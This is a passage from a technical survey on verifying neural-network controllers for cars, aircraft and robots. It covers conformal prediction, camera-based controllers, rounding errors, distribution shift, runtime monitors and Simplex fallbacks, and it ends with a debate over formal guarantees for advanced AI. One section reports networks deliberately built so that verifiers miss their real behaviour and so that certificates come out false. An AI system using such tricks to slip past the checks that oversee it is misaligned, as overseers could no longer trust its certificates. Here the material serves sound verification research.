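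Using one score for the whole trajectory requires much less data than bounding the error at each instant separately. With 50 instants and a total failure probability of 5%, each separate bound could fail only 0.1% of the time and would need at least 999 recorded runs, while the single score needs at least 19.

### What the average leaves out

The probability 1 − δ is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have recorded, but the engineer usually records one set and uses its C for every later run. If that set happens to contain mostly small errors, C will be too low for all of those runs.

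With nine scores and δ = 0.2, 44% of calibration sets give a bound that covers fewer than 80% of future runs, and 7% give one that covers fewer than 60%. More data reduces this variation in coverage but does not remove it. With 459 scores and δ = 0.01, the bound C is the 456th smallest score, and a third of calibration sets still give a bound that covers fewer than 99% of future runs.

To be 99% confident in the bound from this particular calibration set, the engineer can use the largest of the 459 scores. This bound covers fewer than 99% of future runs only if all 459 scores were among the lowest 99% of possible scores, which has a probability of less than 1%. This is the zero-failure calculation applied to prediction errors. Lindemann and colleagues distinguish this guarantee, called calibration-conditional coverage, from marginal coverage, which holds on average.

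The guarantee is also an average over situations. If 10% of drives are in rain, a 90% bound can be valid even if it fails on every rainy drive. The bounds in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) vary with the state, which can reduce this problem.

A related difficulty arises when there are several distinct possible futures. If a car at a junction could turn left or right, a predictor that averages the two will forecast a path straight ahead. Its error is then large whichever way the car turns, and C is large too. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) addresses such cases.

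Exchangeability can fail once a controller uses the bound. If a car keeps further away from pedestrians because of C, the pedestrians may move differently from those in the recordings. The old scores then no longer guarantee the bound, even if the predictor and the road are the same.

### Finding safe regions with a surrogate model

Conformal prediction can also show which conditions are safe. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) represent the uncertain conditions as parameters with a known distribution. They simulate the system for random parameter values, calculate the robustness of each run, and fit a surrogate model that predicts robustness directly from the parameters. The surrogate can be a simple polynomial, a neural network or a Gaussian process (a statistical model that also estimates the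 uncertainty of its predictions).

Conformal prediction then gives a margin d such that the true robustness lies within d of the surrogate's prediction with a chosen probability. A region of parameter values counts as safe if this interval is entirely above zero for every value in the region, unsafe if it is entirely below zero for every value, and unknown otherwise.

Suppose the lead car in the cruise control problem can brake at different rates, and d is 2 m. If the surrogate predicts a robustness of 4 to 9 m for gentle braking, the lower bound is 4 − 2 = 2 m, so that region is safe. If it predicts −1 to 5 m for hard braking, the result is unknown. The tool then divides the region and fits a new surrogate to each part. With many parameters this can produce too many parts, so Fan and colleagues use the Gaussian process to decide where to split.

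In principle, the method can give the required probability with any number of simulations, because fewer simulations only make the interval wider. But by the quantile formula, a 99% interval from fewer than 99 calibration runs is infinitely wide. A small part of a "safe" region can also still contain failures, because the probability refers to a parameter value drawn at random. Each simulation is deterministic, so a particular value either meets the requirement or does not.

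Dividing regions also brings back the problem of repeated checks, because each new test is another chance to pass with a lucky calibration set. A tool that repeatedly splits regions could control the total error by using calibration-conditional bounds with a smaller δ for each new region.

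## Controllers that see through cameras and other sensors

Almost every controller discussed so far receives the state itself or a few numbers that describe it, but a network that steers by camera receives pixels. The requirement still concerns positions and speeds, but no equation gives the image for each position, because the image also depends on the light, the weather and marks on the ground.

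The standard example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network used to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle from each camera image, and a simple rule then uses these estimates to set the steering. Boeing's version has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Researchers who wanted a worst-case proof used a much smaller network that reads 8 × 16 grey pixels. Even for this network, splitting each pixel's range in half would divide the input space into 2¹²⁸ boxes to check. Most of these boxes contain images that look nothing like a runway, and nobody can specify which boxes contain images that do.

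There are four main ways round this problem:

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative camera model | Images labelled with the true state | A proof for every image the model can produce | The model can produce every image the camera will take |
| Error-rate model | Labelled test images | A probability of failure | Each frame's error is a new, independent draw |
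| Perception contract | A limit on the estimation error | A proof for every sequence of errors within the limit | The network stays within the limit |
| State-dependent error bounds | Recorded runs with true states | Reachable sets that hold with a chosen probability | Future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones |

### A network that imitates the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a separate network to produce the images. They took 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator along 200 m of one runway, at positions up to 11 m from the centre line and headings up to 30° off it. They used these to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from the simulator pictures. The generator's inputs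 are the position, the heading and two latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that existing verifiers can handle, with four numbers as input and a steering angle as output. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the lowest and highest steering angle in each, over all values of the latent variables. They then worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. When the aircraft started within 8 m of the centre line and pointed within 2° of straight down the runway, the computed sets stayed on the runway and shrank towards its centre. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards, where it may have no room to turn back.

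The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. As a check, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. This showed that an alternative generator left out large parts of the centre-line dashes. But this comparison cannot reveal conditions missing from the training set. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

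Cai, Fan and Bak explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) that Katz and colleagues made the taxiing proof possible by shrinking the images and replacing their original generator with a smaller imitation of it. Cai, Fan and Bak also applied the approach to emergency braking, where a car with a front camera must stop before it reaches an obstacle.

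*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) is the newest work on this braking problem. Its camera model, called a world model, replaces the GAN's latent variables with physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a proof covers a known set of conditions. The table shows results for 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of starting distances and speeds. A cell counts as falsified if the car fails from at least one start in it.

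| Camera model | Verification method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the verified grey cells needed a backward computation to show that the states reached partway through a run could not lead to a collision in the time left. On the colour problem, all but three of the unresolved cells had not yet been analysed.

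The complete result is for the grey GAN, the less faithful of the two camera models. It scored 0.449 on new images on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match, while the colour world model scored 0.823. Both scores compare generated images with simulated ones, and Akinwande and colleagues state that there is no formal guarantee linking their model to a camera.

Their colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. The simpler network is less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 m against 0.17 m for the original, but in about 10 GPU-hours their method verified 120 cells with it and only 10 with the original.

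### A model built from measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave the images out of the model altogether. They ran Boeing's full network on 11,108 labelled images, on which its average error was 1.2 m in position and 7.9° in heading. They then sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, and counted how often the network confused them. These are the results for heading:

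| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws a position reading and a heading reading at random, using the percentages for the true state. The controller then chooses a turn, and the aircraft moves. This forms a small Markov chain, and PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35° away from it. Neither network size nor pixel count affects the computation, which takes less than 0.1 s for 30 steps.

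According to figures from Păsăreanu and colleagues, an aircraft that is on the line and heading straight turns right by mistake with probability 27%, mostly because the network reads its heading as left. From its new state, it turns right again by mistake with probability 3.7%, which takes it past 35°. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of this failure within two steps. This relies on an assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues state, that the images are independent draws from a distribution that does not change. But if low sun causes the first misreading, it may well cause the second too, and the true figure could then be much higher.

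They also add a run-time guard, a set of rules that reject images the network is likely to misread. About 82% of images pass, and the network reads the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after several rejections in a row it stops the aircraft or switches to a safe mode. The model treats rejections as independent, which gives three in a row a probability of 0.6%, but dirt on the lens could easily cause all three.

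The error rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but they could cover only four steps in two hours. The intervals also don't account for any misreading that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. This misreading can make the controller turn further left.

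### A contract between perception and control

A perception contract specifies which estimates the perception system may return in each state. Engineers prove that the closed loop is safe if every estimate satisfies the contract, and separately test whether the network's estimates satisfy it.

A contract for taxiing might allow estimation errors of up to 1 m in position and 2° in heading. Katz and colleagues' controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees, where p is the estimated position in metres and θ is the estimated heading in degrees. If both errors stay at their limits, the aircraft settles where the formula gives zero, at most (0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2)/0.74 = 2.2 m from the centreline. The runway's edges are 10 m from the centreline, so constant errors within these limits are harmless, but a proof must also cover errors that change at the worst possible moments.

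*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the method to a landing aircraft (6 state variables) and a drone that flies through gates (12 state variables). Its algorithm adjusts the contract using both the data and the safety requirement, and it can identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. The test of the network is the weaker half of the argument because researchers can check the contract only against data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) attributes this limit to the complex ways perception depends on the environment. Its method also uses the contract during operation. The controller infers which true states fit the observation and acts on the riskiest of them.

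Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) provide the proof half of a contract in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, though they do not use that term. Their method assumes that the estimation error always takes the most dangerous value within fixed limits. For aircraft taxiing, they measured a network's errors on simulator images and set the limits to cover a chosen share of them. An aircraft that starts on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 s if the limits cover 99.68% of the measured errors. If they cover 99.7%, the worst sequence of errors drives it off the runway, although other steering gains keep it on.

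The 99.68% figure applies to each reading and is not the probability that a whole run is safe. A 20 s run with one reading per second has 20 readings. If errors are independent, there is a 6% chance that at least one falls outside the limits, and the proof does not cover such a run.

In a second test, a rover drives in the dark, and its possible position error grows by 0.1 m per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each point on a grid, with random errors. These simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found, probably because random errors tend to cancel out while the worst ones keep pushing in the same direction. They used the worst-case analysis to calculate how long the rover can safely drive with its lights off.

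### Error bounds that vary with the state

A single limit has to allow for the worst place on the route, although a camera or laser scanner may be accurate almost everywhere else. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced separate limits for different regions of the state space, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* extends the method to regions in several dimensions. It works as follows:

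1. Record many independent runs of the closed loop, with the true state and the network's estimate at every step.
2. Use some of the runs to divide the state space into regions.
3. For each remaining run, find its largest error in each region. Conformal prediction turns these values into a limit for the region.
4. Compute reachable sets, allowing any error up to the limit of the region that the state is in.

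The failure probabilities of the regions add up, so with five regions that each fail with probability 1%, the whole run stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 95%.

In the first of two tests, an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, and a network estimates its position from blurred images. The method used 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to set the limits. With seven regions, the total size of the reachable sets was 21% smaller than with the best limits that varied over time rather than by region. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48, because a set that overlaps several regions must be split.

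The second test used a model racing car that uses a laser scanner to steer round a corner. With the best state-dependent limits, the car provably stays at least 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm with the time-dependent ones. The total size of the sets was almost the same for both.

### Policies that follow spoken or written instructions

Vision-language-action policies take camera images and an instruction such as "go to the red area", and output robot movements. They are far too large for current verifiers. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore verify only a small part of the policy, a safety module with two layers of 32 units. The large network condenses the images and instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The safety module combines this list with readings from a simple sensor, such as distances from a laser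 scanner, and chooses the action.

The verifier checks the safety module for every possible list, so the result holds even if the large network's reading of the scene is completely wrong. For an indoor robot with the policy SmolVLA, it certified 91.2% of the module's input space. In the rest of that space, a run-time shield replaces unsafe actions. In simulation, the shield reduced the share of runs with a violation from 2.7% to zero, but it also lowered the success rate from 80% to 68%. A real robot with a different version of the policy had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and collided in 28% of runs without it. At 99% confidence, 18 runs without a collision show only that the collision probability with the shield is at most 23%.

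The certificate is also weaker than it sounds because it allows up to 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe. With the module's 27 inputs, that is the volume of a cube 82% as wide as the whole space. The checked properties concern single decisions, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close, so checking them does not prove that the robot's whole path is safe. Corsi and colleagues add that the method cannot express requirements that need vision, such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table.

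Complete policies can still be tested. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 of them in simulation against STL requirements, such as keeping contact forces below 200 N and moving no other object by more than 5 mm. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke at least one requirement in 18% to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs were unsafe. Some of these violations are minor, since moving a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as one.

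### Errors that last for several frames

Suppose a network misreads 1% of frames, and five misreadings in a row cause a crash. If the errors are independent, the probability of misreading five given frames is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At 20 frames per second, the car would crash about once in 140,000 hours of driving.

If every error instead comes from a patch of glare that lasts ten frames, and the network still misreads 1% of frames, there is one patch per 1,000 frames, or one every 50 s. Each patch contains six sequences of five wrong frames, so the probability that the network misreads five given consecutive frames is 0.6%, which is 60 million times as high as with independent errors. The error rate on a shuffled set of test images would be 1% in both cases.

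The error-rate model therefore fails when errors are correlated, because it draws errors independently at each step. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces the problem by building separate TaxiNet models for bright and dark images. Suppose a tenth of runs are dark and have an error rate of 10%, while bright runs have no errors. A single model that redraws the lighting at every step again gives a probability of one in ten billion for five errors in a row. Separate models give one in 100,000 for dark runs, or one in a million overall. They would still fail when glare causes correlated errors, because they treat errors within each lighting condition as independent.

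Proofs that use a generative model or a perception contract still hold when errors are correlated, because they account for the worst image or error at every step. They cover five frames of glare, for example, if the generator can produce glare or the contract allows errors that large. Neither kind of proof gives the probability of failure when these conditions do not hold.

State-dependent bounds also remain valid when errors within a run are correlated, and they are the only one of the four approaches that still gives a valid probability in that case. Each run contributes only its largest error in each region, so it makes no difference whether glare spoils one frame there or ten. The runs must still be independent of each other. If engineers record all 1,500 on one cloudless afternoon, the sun is in nearly the same place every time, and the data provide very little evidence of how the network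 performs when the sun is low.

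## What the guarantee assumes about the real machine

Every proof and estimate so far applies to a model. A guarantee applies to a real car or aircraft only if the computer runs the controller with the assumed timing and arithmetic, the plant behaves as its equations describe, and difficult conditions are no more common than in the simulations. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the proof is correct.

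### One controller, two verdicts

Three tools verified the inverted pendulum under sample-and-hold, but immrax falsified it under continuous feedback. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright and is still falling, at up to 0.2 radians per second, and the controller has only 0.5 s to bring the angle down to 1 radian. With continuous feedback, the run that started with the largest angle and speed missed this deadline.

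A controller usually works better when it reacts faster. Suppose a plant follows ẋ = u and its controller sets u = −30x. With continuous feedback, x shrinks smoothly to zero. If the controller reads x every 0.05 s and holds its action between readings, x is multiplied by 1 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.5 from one reading to the next, so it overshoots zero but still converges to it. With 0.1 s between readings, the factor is −2, and x oscillates with an amplitude that grows without limit.

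The pendulum does the opposite. One plausible reason is that the held torque responds to the slightly larger angle of a moment earlier, so the network pushes a little harder than it would with continuous feedback. The controller must be close to missing its deadline for such a small difference to matter.

A real computer matches neither model exactly, because it needs time to run the network and does not take readings at perfectly regular intervals. A proof for readings every 0.05 s does not cover readings every 0.06 s, or a torque command that arrives 0.01 s late. Engineers can include an uncertain delay in the model, but this makes the reachable sets larger. The differential dynamic logic proof for the simple car allows for irregular readings, because it requires only that the controller act at least once every T seconds.

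### Rounding in the network

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Changing the order of additions can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Each neuron adds up many products, in an order that can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

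Rounding can remove basic properties of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), sometimes decreases as x grows, although the exact function never does.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact outputs and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed some of these changes.

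Those networks were designed to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters in ordinary image classifiers. The tested certifier approves an image if the highest score leads every other score by more than Lε, where ε is the largest allowed change to the image and the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the lead can shrink. For three normally trained networks, Murray's search found false certificates only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none at the sizes that matter in practice, 0.141 to 0.3.

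When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, however, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. The networks kept almost all their accuracy, and the certifier detected no problem. To fix this, Murray requires the lead to exceed the sum of Lε and a proved limit on the rounding error anywhere within distance ε. This check takes milliseconds per image and eliminated few certificates on most of the networks.

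For a controller, engineers could treat the same kind of limit as a disturbance. In a normally trained network as small as the unicycle's, rounding errors should be much smaller than the acceleration error the benchmark already allows. Collision advisories need more care, because a tiny rounding error can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal.

### Worn brakes and wet floors

A machine's behavior changes with age, load and weather. The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues assumed that the car behind can brake at 5 m/s² or more, which gave a safe separation of 38.75 m at 30 m/s. If wear reduces its braking to 4 m/s², the safe separation rises to 61.25 m, and a car that still keeps only 38.75 m can hit the car in front.

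An engineer can guard against this by assuming 4 m/s² from the start, but the car must then keep a longer distance even when its brakes are new. The engineer can also repeat the proof after each change, though this can be slow with a neural certificate.

When the change affects only a known part of the state space, some of the old guarantee may still hold. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) gives a way to calculate how much. It starts from the reach-avoid certificate of Žikelić and colleagues. This certificate uses a function V that is at most 1 at the start, and it proves that the system succeeds with probability at least p.

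Suppose the dynamics change in some region in an unknown way, and let m be the smallest value of V there. The method assumes the worst and counts every visit to the region as a failure. To enter it, a run must climb from a value of at most 1 to at least m, which happens with probability at most 1/m by Ville's inequality. Outside the region, V still falls on average as before. The success probability is therefore at least

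min(p, 1 − 1/m).

If m is less than 1, no guarantee remains. Lutz and colleagues prove that this formula gives the highest probability the old certificate can support when nothing is known about the new dynamics.

In one example, a robot moves between the rooms of a warehouse, and a certificate proves that it has at least an 88% chance of getting from room 4 to room 5 without hitting a wall. The floor of room 2 then becomes unpredictable. The robot does not need to enter that room, but V falls to about 3.3 somewhere in it, so the guarantee drops to 1 − 1/3.3, or about 70%.

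The guarantee for a longer journey from room 0 to room 8 falls to zero because the original route passed through room 2. Each stage has its own certificate, so the method can look for another route, and it finds one with a guarantee of 33%. In tests with seven different changed rooms, the quick calculation gave an average guarantee of 38% for the whole journey. Training new certificates from scratch gave 20% and took about 1,000 times as much computation. Refining the old certificates gave 42%, so the quick calculation loses a little precision.

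VeRecycle cannot help with worn brakes or a heavier load, because these change the dynamics everywhere, including at the starting states, where V is at most 1. Someone also has to notice the change and know which states it affects.

### When real conditions differ from the simulated ones

A statistical guarantee also depends on the distribution of conditions. Suppose simulations show that a controller fails in at most 1% of runs. Real runs follow a different distribution, and the total variation distance η measures how different. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Failure is an event, so its real probability is at most

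1% + η.

For example, suppose the simulator contains only dry roads, but 5% of real drives are in rain and the rest match the simulation. Then η is at most 0.05, and the controller fails in at most 6% of real drives. It could come close to that limit if it failed in every rainy drive.

More simulations can reduce the 1% but not η. With η = 0.05, even if a controller never fails in simulation, the guaranteed limit on its failure rate is still 5%. Supporting a target such as aviation's 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour would require showing that η is below 10⁻⁹, which takes at least as much real data as measuring the failure rate directly.

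Conformal prediction can allow for a shift in the same way. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, note that a bound that holds with probability β in simulation holds with probability at least β − η in use, where η is the size of the shift. In one case study by Lindemann and colleagues, the estimated shift was 0.129. With 99 recorded errors and no shift, the 80th smallest is an 80% bound on the next error, but with that shift the engineer has to use the 93rd smallest. No recorded error then gives a 90% bound, because the shift is larger than the 10% chance of failure that such a bound allows.

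Total variation covers every possible event, which makes it pessimistic. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) compares only the distributions of a single cost, using the largest gap in one direction between their cumulative distribution functions. This is enough if failure means the cost exceeds a limit. The calculation can still be too cautious, because some shifts make the original bound more reliable.

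### Many simulations and a few real trials

An engineer who cannot bound η in advance can test the real machine, but such tests are slow and expensive. The hardware trials of Curcio and colleagues, for instance, were too few to establish a low failure rate. Several recent methods therefore use a few real trials to correct the results of many simulations.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. The engineer repeats 60 of those trials on the real robot. It succeeds in 48 of them, compared with 53 in simulation. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 8.3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 8.3 = 81.7%. The correction removes any constant bias, and its accuracy depends on how much the difference between simulation and reality varies from trial to trial.

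With a true success rate of 80%, a single real outcome has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the simulator is wrong in 5% of the matched trials, the difference between the real and simulated outcomes has a variance of at most 0.05, so each real trial is as informative as about three without the simulator. If it is wrong in 20%, the variance can reach 0.2, in which case the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator.

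*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. With 60 matched trials and 700 further simulations, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. By the paper's measure of trials saved, matching this result with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. In a test where simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated, the simulations gave no benefit.

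The gain can be much larger when the simulator reconstructs recorded drives. In *Sim2Val* (2025), combining simulations with 138 real passes through intersections gave as narrow an interval for the closest distance to another vehicle as 807 real passes alone. The simulated and real values had a correlation of 0.995. But Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals from such methods rely on an estimated variance, so with few trials the intervals can miss the true value more often than stated.

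Matched trials are not always possible, because nobody can recreate every real scene in a simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson et al., 2026) instead trains a network to predict the real result, using data from simulators, older policies or other cities. This reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, equivalent to running about 1.6 times as many real trials. The training data can come from anywhere, but the trials used for the final correction must come from the conditions in which the machine will operate and must not be used in training.

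Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators in another way. For every possible value μ of the true success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against that value. Before each real trial, the gambler chooses a stake λ. If the result is y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − μ).

If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, so by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The method therefore rules out every value of μ for which the gambler reaches £20. The remaining values form a 95% confidence interval, which stays valid however often the engineer checks it.

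The simulators only help choose the stakes. Against μ = 0.5, a stake of 0.4 multiplies the money by 1.2 after each success, so ruling out that value takes 17 successes in a row. A stake of 1 multiplies the money by 1.5, so 8 successes in a row are enough. If the simulators correctly predict a high success rate, the gambler can bet more. If they are wrong, the gambler loses money and the interval stays wide, but its 95% confidence still holds.

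Across synthetic data and tests with three kinds of robot, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials, but only 10% narrower with at most 10 trials. A deliberately biased set of simulators still narrowed the intervals by 23% on average, but the results varied widely.

These figures are weak evidence that realistic simulation helps, because many of the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions unrelated to the robot being tested. For a humanoid robot that had to follow movement commands, three variants of a physics simulation and much larger sets of artificial distributions performed about equally well overall, although the physics variants narrowed the interval faster in the first few trials.

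### Checking the model while the machine runs

Engineers can also check the assumptions during operation by using the formulas that ModelPlex derives from a proved model as monitors (Mitsch and Platzer, *ModelPlex*, 2016). For the simple car, one monitor checks each chosen velocity against the control envelope before the car uses it. Another compares successive measurements and raises an alarm if the car has moved further than its velocity allows or if more than T seconds have passed.

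As long as every check passes, the proof covers the real run, so the car has been safe up to that point. After an alarm the proof no longer applies, and the car may already have moved too far. Engineers can leave a safety margin by proving safety for a model with a bounded disturbance and raising the alarm before the deviation reaches that bound. The monitors also rely on measurements, so they would miss a perception error that shifts every position by the same amount.

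An alarm is useful only if the machine can then do something safe. In the Simplex architecture, which Sha describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple, verified controller takes over when the state gets close to the edge of the region from which the simple controller can still recover. The complex controller can be a network of any size, because the safety argument does not depend on what it does. The argument requires that the simple controller, the monitor and the switch all work, and that the simple controller takes over in time.

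Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and the verified fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². The brakes act 0.3 s after a sensor reading, and during that time the network might accelerate the car at 2 m/s². The car would then travel 6.1 m and reach 20.6 m/s before braking, and would need another 42.4 m to stop. The fallback must therefore take over while the gap is still at least 48.5 m. The table shows the speed at which the car hits the obstacle if the fallback takes over later, or if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s².

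| Gap at the reading that triggers the switch | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 49 m | stops in time | 12.9 m/s |
| 40 m | 9.2 m/s | 14.9 m/s |
| 30 m | 13.6 m/s | 16.8 m/s |

A late switch still reduces the speed of the collision, but the guarantee no longer holds. The wet-road column shows that the fallback relies on its own model, which can also be wrong. An earlier switch gives more protection but interrupts the network more often. A safe fallback is also much harder to design for some machines, such as aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

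### What regulators ask for

Regulators treat proofs and simulations as parts of a larger body of evidence. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers learned systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The network must stop learning before it enters service. Developers have to define the conditions in which it will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify the network again after installing it on its final hardware. This last step addresses the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. The guidance mentions formal methods as one way to provide evidence. It is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

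The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also separates systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning. The agency plans to introduce AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated road vehicles combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with tests on tracks and public roads. Manufacturers may use simulations if they show that the simulations are credible, partly by comparing them with physical tests. The regulation suggests an indicative limit on acceptable risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence from driving alone would take about 46 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure formula.

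In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve driving software before sale. The agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and it can order recalls. Much of the evidence about how safe a learned driving system is therefore comes from its record on the road.

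### Could such proofs cover advanced AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from cars and aircraft to AI systems in general. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

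The main argument is that testing cannot rule out rare failures in situations nobody thought to test, and that a very capable system could do great harm in just one of them. Other safety-critical industries expect quantitative evidence of safety, and on this view powerful AI should meet at least the same standard.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is only about symbols, and that the most serious threats from AI involve processes that nobody can model well enough. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of how it affects the human body and precise data about the people exposed to it. Specifications raise a similar difficulty, because "do not harm anyone" is much harder to write as a formula than "keep a gap of 10 m".

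Supporters reply that a useful model doesn't have to describe the whole world. A system that manages a power grid needs a model of the grid, and its specification can limit voltages and frequencies without defining harm in general. The model can also include wide ranges of uncertainty where knowledge is poor. AI systems could help write both models and proofs, which people or simple programs would check. Monitors could check for signs that the model is wrong and switch control to a safe fallback, as in Simplex.

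The size of the AI system is not necessarily an obstacle, because a verifier can check each proposed action against a control envelope without analysing the network that proposed it. The case for verification is therefore strongest for tasks like running the power grid, where engineers already have equations and can measure how far they are from reality. Wide uncertainty ranges help less elsewhere. In the collision-avoidance study by Katz and colleagues, the first bound was useless, and the researchers could improve it only because they had an exact model to refine. A comparable proof for a system that talks to millions of people would need a model of how people respond to what they read, with a known limit on the model's error.
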